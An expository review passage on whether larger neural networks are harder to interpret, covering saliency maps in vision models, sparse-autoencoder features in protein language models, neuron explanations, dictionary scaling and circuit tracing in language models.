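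Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether size improves these maps. They used 11 networks from three families, with 6.9 million to 303 million parameters, and five ways of making maps. Their pictures came from one collection of pets and two of chest X-rays, showing COVID-19 infections and collapsed lungs. Each collection included outlines of the relevant areas. One of their two measures was:

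rank accuracy = outlined pixels among the K highest-ranked pixels ÷ K

Here K is the number of pixels inside the outline, so a perfect map scores 1.

Larger networks did not consistently produce better maps. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 tests comparing sizes within a family, and 42 showed a statistically significant difference. The largest network came first in only 11 of those 42, or about a quarter. Each family had two to four sizes, so the largest would come first by chance between a quarter and half of the time. Most of the differences were very small.

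Pretraining on another image collection gave no clearer result. Of 60 tests, 15 favoured the pretrained network, 15 favoured the one trained from scratch and 30 found no significant difference. One of the two pretrained networks did not finish learning on two of the three collections, so the even split is weak evidence about pretraining in general.

The maps may be too poor to show an effect of size. A random map's rank accuracy equals, on average, the share of the picture inside the outline. The table compares that baseline with the range of average scores across all networks and methods.

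| Pictures | Random map | Actual maps |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18% | 20–38% |
| Pets | 30% | 29–46% |
| Collapsed lungs | 1.4% | 1–3% |

Yet almost all the networks classified the COVID-19 and pet pictures nearly perfectly, so a network can be highly accurate even when its maps barely pick out the right area. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that some networks may rely on evidence outside the outlines.

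If so, a low score does not mean that a network is hard to understand. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs by spotting a tube that doctors insert to treat them. A map that highlighted only the tube would show what the network was detecting, but it would score zero if the tube lay outside the outline.

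## What do protein models show where human knowledge runs out?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with one letter for each of about 20 common types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model learns from these strings much as an ordinary language model learns from text. It is trained to predict hidden letters, about 15% of each sequence, from the rest. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so a model that predicts letters well picks up information about which parts touch.

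Protein models let researchers vary size while keeping task breadth fixed. The ESM-2 family runs from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, and every member learned the same task from protein sequences alone. The models also have skills that no person has. For example, ESMFold, a program built on the 3-billion-parameter version, can predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Because biologists have labelled many proteins in detail, researchers can check which of a model's features match existing knowledge and examine those that don't. Capability still rises with size within the family, so protein models don't separate the effects of the two.

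### Known biology in a small model

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou studied the smallest ESM-2 model, which has six layers of 320 neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 10,000 features on each layer, then compared features and neurons with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts curate. A match required an F1 above 0.5. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons.

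Part of that gap arises because the dictionary has about 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. About 25% of the features matched, compared with 14% of the neurons. The range of concepts is better evidence that the autoencoder helped, since its features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons only 15. Having more chances to match can't explain this on its own, because the random-weight models matched none.

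The count also depends on what qualifies as a match. One feature is active at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, a type of enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. The database labels a stretch of several hundred amino acids in each enzyme, so the feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a labelled stretch as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. This rule is sensible because the feature does pick out the right enzymes, but the match doesn't explain what is special about those two positions.

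Even with this rule, Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features across the model's layers. The model is tiny by current standards and was trained only on protein sequences, so a low parameter count and a narrow task were not enough to make most of its features easy to name.

Some features go unmatched because the list of Swiss-Prot concepts is incomplete. One group of features without a match responds to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes. Missing labels on individual proteins also lower scores. Suppose a feature is active on all 100 proteins that have a certain binding site, but biologists have labelled the site in only 30 of them. The feature's recall is 1 and its precision is 0.3, so its F1 is 0.46 and it fails the test. A model can therefore score lower for detecting something that people have overlooked. Simon and Zou used such disagreements to suggest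 labels that the database may be missing.

### A model 375 times larger

Parsan, Yang and Yang made a similar comparison in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, using the ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They used a dictionary of 20,480 features for each model and an expanded list of 476 concepts. The table shows how many concepts matched at least one feature. The ranges cover two autoencoder designs, and the last row includes some smaller categories.

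| Kind of concept | On the list | Matched in the 8M model | Matched in the 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 50–72 | 193–195 |
| Regions | 55 | 10–13 | 19–20 |
| Motifs | 37 | 2–3 | 5–6 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| All concepts | 476 | 72–95 | 233 |

Domains, self-contained units that recur in many proteins, make up 54% of the list but account for about 89% of the larger model's gain, probably because the larger model has learned about more protein families. Parsan and colleagues cite evidence that protein models mostly memorise and look up patterns of amino acids that evolved together, rather than learning the physics of folding. A model with more parameters can store more of these patterns, much as Huang and colleagues' larger networks kept more of the rare tasks.

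So the small model's low score may reflect missing concepts more than features that are hard to interpret. If the model never learned to recognise a domain, no autoencoder can find a feature for it. To measure interpretability separately, researchers could first use probes to find the concepts that both models contain to the same degree, then compare how well single features match those concepts. The existing head-to-head comparison doesn't do this. The 3B model had the higher F1 on more than 400 concepts, by 0.25 on average, but that may be because the model detects those concepts more accurately.

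Using the same dictionary size for both models further complicates the result. The 20,480 features are 64 times the small model's width and only 8 times the large model's, which should favour the small model. But both autoencoders also kept 100 features active for each amino acid. Those 100 features had to describe 2,560 numbers in the large model and only 320 in the small one, so the small model's autoencoder had little need to find economical, meaningful features.

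*InterPLM*'s results suggest that Parsan and colleagues' set-up hurt the small model. Simon and Zou matched 33% of their concepts in the same 8M model, using a smaller dictionary and a different autoencoder, whereas Parsan and colleagues matched 15–20% of theirs. The concept lists were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of procedure seems to matter about half as much as a 375-fold increase in model size. The larger model probably still covers more known concepts, since it matched 49%, which exceeds even the higher figure for the small one.

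That 49% is the share of the human list that the model's features covered. The larger model's best dictionary produced 2,677 pairs of a feature and a matching concept, so at most 13% of its features matched anything on the list. In the small model, the limit was 4%. The number of alien concepts could therefore grow even as coverage of the list rises.

The unmatched features may matter a great deal to what the model can do. ESMFold's predicted shapes for 17 test proteins were off by an average of 2.9 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) when it received activations from only the final layer of the 3B language model. The error was 3.2 ångströms when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced those activations, and 15.1 without any activations from the language model. The autoencoder therefore preserves nearly all of the information needed to predict these shapes, even if most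 of its features are unmatched. Researchers could measure how much the matched features contribute by rebuilding the activations from them alone. If the error rose towards 15 ångströms, the model's ability would depend mostly on the unmatched features.

### A description for every feature

In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub released ESMC, a newer family of protein models with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. Biohub (2026) reports training ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences. To interpret the largest model, its researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 60 of 80 and had AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5, write a description of each feature. According to Yoo's slides on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, the preprint by Candido and colleagues that presents ESMC, the agents proposed a description, checked it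 against proteins held back for the purpose, and tried again.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting categories, the largest of which are structural motifs (3,096 features) and sites where proteins bind other molecules (2,984). These categories seem at first to solve the problem of unnamed features.

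But these descriptions may be inaccurate. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* explains that the agents map features onto known biology from protein databases. This method will tend to give even an unknown concept the nearest familiar description. According to the notes that accompany *ESMC SAE Features*, the published table of descriptions, the descriptions may miss the nuances of features that have complex meanings or little activity in Swiss-Prot, and each description is reliable only above a certain level of activation.

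Some entries are very precise. Feature 7 marks one position in the seven-amino-acid repeat of coiled coils, which are long helices that wind around each other. Feature 9's description is less precise, covering the repeats in collagen, helices that cross cell membranes, and stretches rich in proline or glycine. From the description alone, we can't tell whether the feature mixes unrelated concepts or tracks one property that all three share and that biologists have not named.

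Feature 1 shows the other problem, which is that biologists have hardly studied the proteins that activate it most, so the agents had to work from weaker examples. Its description mentions flexible stretches of secreted proteins, plus a minority of proteins that bind lipids. Its highest activation across 208 million proteins is 18.8, but among the Swiss-Prot proteins in the table the highest is 12.9 and the fourth highest is only 7.8.

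The descriptions also don't show how interpretability changes with size, because they exist for only one autoencoder on one model. A comparison is possible, though, because Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* lists dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features for all three models. *NFEmbed*, which used the models to predict enzyme activity, gives their widths as 960, 1,152 and 2,560. Researchers could compare the smallest and largest models once with dictionaries of equal size and once with dictionaries roughly proportional to width, such as 8,192 features for the smallest (8.5 times its width) and 16,384 for the largest (6.4 times). If the same agents described both sets of features, scores on held-out proteins would show which model's features were easier to describe.

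Candido and colleagues do compare, across model sizes, how well a simple probe predicts contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. According to Yoo, the probe learned from only 20 examples, and its precision on 20,775 others rose with parameter count. A probe can't learn much from 20 examples, so the larger models must already represent contacts in a simple form. Precision eventually stopped rising for the older ESM-2 models, which the slides attribute to their much smaller training set of about 50 million sequences. A well-understood human concept therefore became easier to read as the models grew, as long as they had enough data. As with the Swiss-Prot matches, the larger models may contain more information about contacts rather than represent the same information more clearly.

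### Noise, unnamed biology or an alien concept?

When a feature matches no database label, the first explanation to check is that the list of labels is too short. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried describing the 8M model's features by the shape of the protein instead. For each position, they took 44 measurements of the surrounding 21 amino acids, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists, along with a rough summary of which amino acids are present. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements where each feature is active.

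In the model's last layer, 94% of features had a statistically significant link with these measurements, and 68% had one with database labels at the same level of detail. In the second layer, the figures were 84% and 42%. Many features that don't seem to correspond to a protein function may therefore follow the local shape of the chain.

Setlur and colleagues point out that the links may be weak. A typical feature is active at about 1% of positions in a protein, so random guessing scores about 0.01 out of 1 on their measure. A classifier could reliably beat that and still be wrong most of the time. A classifier that combines 44 measurements shows that the feature follows some pattern, but someone still has to put the pattern into words to give people a description they can use.

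An unmatched feature could instead be an artefact of the autoencoder. Liu, Lei and colleagues, who developed the alternative ProtSAE, warn that ordinary autoencoders' features often mix several concepts. Retraining with a different random seed can help rule out an artefact. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), which examines the part of ESMFold that folds the protein, also tests whether a feature that seems to represent something complex merely tracks one type of amino acid. *InterPLM* showed with random-weight models that this is a real risk.

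Researchers can also test whether the model uses a feature without knowing what the feature means. Parsan and colleagues ran such a test on a feature whose meaning was known, which tracks how strongly amino acids repel water. When they turned it down, the predicted surface of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, became 31.5% more exposed to water. The predicted shape changed even when ESMFold received the correct sequence. The same intervention on an unnamed feature would show that the model relies on it, but the feature could represent a pattern with no significance in nature.

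To show that an unnamed feature reflects real biology, researchers need evidence from outside the model. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) used laboratory experiments that change a protein's amino acids and measure how well each mutant works. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature, the more function the protein lost, although the autoencoder wasn't trained on the laboratory results. These features already had names, such as "ATP binding site", but the method doesn't depend on the names, so it might also provide evidence about unnamed features.

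If mutations that silence an unnamed feature also damage the protein, the feature probably tracks something that matters to the protein. A fair test would compare these mutations with others at positions that evolution has preserved equally well. Otherwise the feature might only mark important positions in general, which a biologist could find without a neural network.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) suggest that features which predict a protein's properties but have no known function may reflect unknown mechanisms. So far this is a hypothesis. Biohub's announcement reports laboratory tests of newly designed proteins, 15–88% of which bound their targets, depending on the format. These tests confirm that the models have useful knowledge, but they don't test any of the features with no known function.

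Hu and colleagues come closer, though still without a laboratory experiment. They trained a simple classifier to assign enzymes to one of seven broad classes, using ESMC's features, and tested it on narrower groups of enzymes it had never seen. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used three-letter fragments of the sequence and 14.3% for guessing. The features therefore capture something general about how enzymes work. They also identified 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes, but chose them by searching existing annotations for keywords, so confirming one in a laboratory would not show that an unnamed feature had revealed new biology.

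If an unnamed feature passes all these tests, researchers could find out whether it is alien or only unfamiliar by adapting the chess study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. They could show structural biologists a set of proteins with the feature's activity marked, then ask them to predict where it will be active in new proteins. If the biologists fail but a small classifier succeeds with the same examples, that would be some evidence that the concept is alien, though poor teaching or a badly chosen dictionary could produce the same result. If capability explains the difficulty, experts should fail more often on features from the 6B model than on features from the 300M one.

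The evidence about memorisation suggests that protein models may mostly store patterns from particular families. If so, many unnamed features could be facts that any biologist would understand at once, such as two positions that always change together in one family of bacterial enzymes. They would lack names only because there are so many of them and nobody has had a reason to write them down. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes protein function as too vast to characterise fully by experiment. If the unnamed features are facts of this kind, a larger model would take more total effort to explain because it has stored more of them, even if people could understand each one.

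## Are larger language models harder to explain?

Larger protein models seem to store more facts, though each fact may be no harder to understand. The same could be true of language models on a much greater scale, because they learn from text about almost everything. A larger language model might be harder to explain because its neurons and features are harder to name, because it has more of them, or because it takes more steps to reach an answer. A long calculation could be confusing even if each part is easy to name.

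Language models of different sizes, including frontier models, usually also differ in training data and skill. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. Their training data are therefore equally broad, although the larger models still learn more from them.

### What neurons showed in 2023

In 2023, OpenAI reported that its automated method of explaining neurons worked poorly for larger models, which suggested that neurons get harder to explain as models grow. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), also report that scores fall sharply as the model being explained gets larger.

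OpenAI suggested that later layers might be why larger models score lower. Scores fell with depth even within a single model, and larger models usually have more layers. A neuron near the input can respond to a single word, while a later one may depend on the topic of a whole passage, which is harder to explain briefly. If this is the reason, depth matters more than parameter count, and widening a model without adding layers might not lower its scores.

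A model may also have clear features even if its neurons score low. Atkinson and Feucht describe how OpenAI's researchers searched for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. They started with a random direction, then repeatedly had GPT-4 explain it and adjusted it to fit the explanation better. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. But the researchers had optimised these directions to be explainable, so the model doesn't necessarily use them.

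Another 2023 study, "Finding Neurons in a Haystack", found almost the opposite trend. It trained sparse probes, which detect a concept from only a few neurons, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes covered more than 100 concepts, such as whether a passage is in French. On average, larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons, but the trend varied between concepts. Some gained a dedicated neuron as the models grew, some split into more specific features, and others barely changed.

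Both results could be right, because a sparse probe finds the best neurons for a concept, whereas an average score includes the unclear ones. In the theoretical model of Dravid and colleagues, a larger network has more clean neurons, but they make up a smaller share of the total, so sparse probes would do better while the average score fell. A larger model also gives the probe more neurons to choose from, which improves the chance of a close match even if neurons are no clearer on average.

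Some neurons may need no explanation. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and recorded only whether each neuron activated. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Counting the model's neurons would therefore overstate how much work it takes to explain the model. But a neuron that seems dead might activate only on rare text, such as a phrase in an uncommon language, and larger models are more likely to have learned rare things.

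### Larger models need larger dictionaries

After these results, many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) measured how an autoencoder's dictionary has to grow with the model it describes. It used a series of OpenAI models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup and were designed to differ mainly in size. Each autoencoder could use 32 features at a time. Larger models needed dictionaries with more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly in those models.

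For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that relates the error to the number of features in the dictionary, n, and the number active at once. With 32 active features, it reduces to roughly:

error = 0.20 + 1.49 ÷ n^0.163

Always guessing the average activations would give an error of 1. The formula gives an error of about 0.30 with 16 million features, the size of Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, and about 0.27 with 160 million. In both cases, 0.20 of the error doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a list of sparse features can't capture.

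The simplest interpretation is that larger models contain more features. Gao and colleagues expected GPT-4 to need many features because of its broad capabilities. But the autoencoder's limit of 32 active features could explain part of the trend. If a larger model uses more features at once, the autoencoder has to leave some out, however large its dictionary is. A similar limit complicated the comparison of small and large protein models.

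Researchers may be able to enlarge a dictionary to suit a larger model without making each feature harder to name. Larger dictionaries did better on most of Gao and colleagues' measures of quality, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the best-scoring features in Gemma 2 9B came from the largest dictionary. But these results compare dictionaries for the same model, so they can't show whether a larger model's features are as clear as a smaller one's.

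Coverage is a bigger problem. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in one of GPT-4's layers with their largest dictionary's reconstruction, they recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. Yet GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% as much computing power. The final improvements in a large model's predictions are small but take most of the training. An explanation that misses them could miss much of what distinguishes a frontier model from a weaker one.

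Before 2024, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues' group had succeeded only with a one-layer transformer, so applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet was an important test. Many of the resulting features were abstract but easy to name. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of such flaws.

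Abstract features like these could make a large model easier to describe, because one feature can replace several narrow ones. But Templeton and colleagues studied only the middle layer of one model, whose size Anthropic did not disclose, and described their set of features as incomplete. Their results show that a large commercial model contains many features people can name. It is still unclear whether such features are more or less common than in a small model.

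### The 2026 return to neurons

By 2026, neurons looked much easier to interpret than they had in 2023. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, while the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. Cammarata recalls that OpenAI's 2023 study found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

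The model in that study, GPT-2 XL, has about a twentieth as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. The tools, the models' design and the standard for clarity also differ, so the comparison does not show that neurons become clearer as models grow. One neuron that Cammarata describes began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". A strict judge might say that it has three meanings, but Cammarata sees a single function that has expanded. The essay acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

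To separate the effects of size and better tools, researchers would have to repeat the 2026 audit on small models, including GPT-2 XL. Cammarata does report similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. If these results hold up, neurons don't become much harder to name between tens of billions and trillions of parameters, even though the larger models are also more capable.

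The essay's most direct test of size used image models. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range in size and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller networks had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. The larger networks therefore had more parts to name, though each part was still easy to name. This may not hold for language models, since text covers far more subjects than the photographs used to train InceptionV1.

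The essay drew praise and scepticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internals that researchers understand at under 0.01%. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

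Shone and Dunlap found another reason why earlier studies may have made neurons seem too complicated. They used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases, which connects two topics that otherwise seem unrelated.

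The neuron's output makes it easier to name but doesn't fully explain it. To predict when the model will add "John", a researcher still has to know about both the tool and the Gospel, and perhaps about many other people called John. Looking at outputs therefore shifts some of the explanation from the neuron to the parts of the model that activate it.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Researchers therefore don't have to learn an entirely new way of representing concepts for each layer, which would make deeper models much harder to explain. Extra layers still add neurons and steps of computation. None of these findings directly compares models of different sizes.

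### Explanations written by AI agents

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated meanings.

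In one of three tests, a judge model used the descriptions to decide whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison text was random, so even a broad description could pass. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

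The third test was to write new text that would activate the neuron. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that the agents had found what the neurons respond to, because a description that only summarised familiar examples would probably not lead to such text.

The descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Weak activations matter less, but they are numerous and may be most important in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire research, points out that a major reason for studying language models' internals was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. Descriptions that work on ordinary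 text may fail when a model behaves unexpectedly.

Agents make it much easier to name many parts of a model, but more powerful explainers aren't always better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. The best explainers were Llama-3.1-8B itself and its close relative Llama-3-8B, and both did significantly better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The paper suggests that an explainer does better when its own activations resemble those of the model it describes. If so, using one explainer of this kind for a whole model family could make some sizes look easier to explain only because they are more like the explainer. Letting each model explain itself would avoid that problem but create another, because the larger models would also be more capable explainers.

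### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's experts on each token, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They tested one model, whereas the counts from inneratom-ai were made with the same 2.9% limit on models of different sizes. The table shows the figures for Gemma 3 and three other families of dense models.

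| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, the larger model needs more neurons, but the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The Granite model with 2 billion parameters needs more neurons than the OLMo model with 7 billion, so how developers designed or trained each family must also affect the number.

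The 2.9% limit may be less strict for larger models. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the same change in predictions probably means the loss of far more internal structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. Destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might leave many common predictions roughly right, because the remaining 5% could handle them. If so, the counts for large models omit more of the rare and specialised mechanisms, and the true increase is steeper than the table suggests.

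Another effect works in the opposite direction. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. It is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. The larger model therefore has to keep its predictions closer to the original, which may require more neurons. Testing several absolute and relative limits would show how much the trend depends on the choice of limit.

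The count for the mixture of experts depends even more on the procedure. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared expert, which is always active, untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the proportion of neurons kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced it to 12% for the same rise in loss. The model is sparse by every one of these measures, but using the lowest figure could easily make a comparison with a dense model wrong.

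inneratom-ai also checked how much expert neurons owe their apparent specialisation to the router's sorting of tokens, which may have flattered the experts in Herbst and colleagues' study too. In two other mixtures of experts, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. Part of the apparent clarity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

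### Following a computation through the model

Methods for finding circuits aim to show how a model's parts produce an answer. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether these methods work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model, once it has identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question, picks the matching letter. The methods worked, and the researchers found a small set of attention heads and neuron layers that directly affect the choice of letter.

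Explaining what those heads detect was harder. On ordinary questions, some of the heads seemed to track an answer's position in the list. With random labels instead of the usual letters, position explained only part of what the heads did. The researchers didn't compare Chinchilla with smaller models, so its size may not be the cause. Tiny networks that combine reorderings were also hard to explain, and two incomplete explanations of them each passed several tests.

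A 2024 study led by Curt Tigges offers a better comparison because it tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on 300 billion tokens. In one task, the models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A model can do this by finding the names, identifying which one appears twice, and copying the other.

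In the study, models of different sizes learned the tasks after reading similar amounts of text, and often used the same kinds of parts and the same overall algorithm. Particular attention heads sometimes changed roles during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. However, larger models generally used larger circuits. A short explanation of the algorithm could therefore apply to the whole model family, but a complete list of the parts would generally be longer for larger models.

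Since these models learned from identical data, task breadth can't explain the larger circuits. The tasks were also simple enough for small models to learn, so we learn little from them about the computations that only a large model can perform, which may be the hardest to explain.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied more complicated behaviour with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model responds to a particular prompt. They built the graphs by replacing the model's neurons with sparse features from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer does. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed the model identifying Texas and then using it to find Austin.

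The graphs gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding the graph for a prompt of just tens of words could take a person a few hours. These figures apply to one model and one set of tools, so they can't show that size made the task harder without a success rate for smaller models on the same prompts.

Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Sharing can make an explanation much shorter. If a model knows 1,000 concepts in three languages and has a separate feature for each concept in each language, there are 3,000 features to name. If it shares them all, there are 1,000, plus whatever it needs to choose the right language. Some of larger models' breadth may therefore come from general mechanisms, much as networks trained on 15 related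 tasks reused their motifs. But Haiku was also more capable than the smaller model, so the extra sharing could be due to capability rather than size.

Researchers can now trace some of the same computations without a transcoder. Arora and colleagues used the model's ordinary neurons to follow the steps from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the separate steps, and changing them changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. Replacements such as transcoders add their own errors, so working with neurons removes one source of difficulty unrelated to the model's complexity.

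Facts can involve more neurons than these examples suggest. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because it could recall the fact through several paths. The neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still understand them. A complete explanation has to include all the paths, even though each part may be clear.

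### Failures on realistic tasks

Most of these studies chose short prompts with a definite answer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to explain mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks, mainly using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on track. They then calculated how much each input token and each internal state contributed to the model's preference for the wrong one:

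difference = score of the wrong token − score of the alternative

If a model writes "7" where "9" would have led to the right solution, the method traces the difference between the two digits' scores back through the layers. Using the difference removes whatever supports both digits equally, such as signals that a number should come next.

This requires a clear point at which the model went wrong, and most failures didn't have one that met the researchers' standard. Roughly 196 of 926 failures across the four benchmarks were usable, with the share ranging from 17.0% for tasks in which the model acts as an agent to 40.7% for mathematics problems. The method gave informative results for only some of the usable cases. The share is low partly because Tan and colleagues used a strict selection rule, which required that the alternative token actually lead to a correct answer.

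Input length was another obstacle. Failures on the agent benchmark averaged 12,374 tokens, compared with 54 on an instruction-following test. Tracing each neuron's contribution through inputs this long often took too much computation, so Tan and colleagues analysed groups of activations instead. This difficulty arose in a model with only 4 billion parameters. Larger models can take on longer and more open-ended tasks, so their behaviour may be harder to trace even if the same short task is no harder to trace in a large model than in a small one.

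More capable models may also do more of their reasoning where people can't read it. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can read the intermediate steps a model writes down, though the text may leave things out, but they have to recover internal steps from the model's activations. A longer internal computation could be harder to explain even if every neuron in it has a clear meaning.

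That example links difficulty to capability more closely than to size, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts. Lindsey also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to decompose whole models to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the team increasingly has to investigate specific cases of misbehaviour. Such an investigation may need to explain only the parts of the model that affected one decision, so it could succeed while most of the model remains unexplained.

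### Comparing sizes at equal skill

Training on identical text removes one confounding factor, but a larger Pythia model still predicts text better than a smaller one. Researchers could separate size from skill by using the checkpoints that EleutherAI saved during training. A large model reaches a given prediction loss earlier than a small one, so they could compare the fully trained 410-million-parameter model with the 6.9-billion-parameter model at the point where its loss was the same. The larger model would have read less text, but from the same collection.

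For each checkpoint, AI agents could describe a random sample of neurons, using copies of the models with random weights as a control. Researchers could then trace tasks that both models perform equally well and count the neurons needed for an equally accurate prediction. If the larger model's neurons were just as easy to describe but it still needed more of them, parameter count would increase the total effort even without a difference in skill. If both models needed the same number, most of the increase in the Gemma 3 counts would probably come from what the larger models had learned.

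## Can training choices make a network clearer at the same size and skill?

Comparing models of different sizes at equal skill would separate the effect of size from that of skill, but interpretability difficulty might also depend on how developers train a network. They choose an objective, which defines what counts as a good output, and sometimes add constraints, such as a limit on how many weights the network can use. Training also follows a particular path from the starting weights to the final ones. If changing the objective, constraints or path makes a network much clearer while its size, skill and task breadth stay roughly the same, those three factors don't fully explain the difficulty.

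### Forcing most weights to zero

In a dense network, nearly every weight is in use, so one neuron can affect thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to write Python code using far fewer connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many other neurons.

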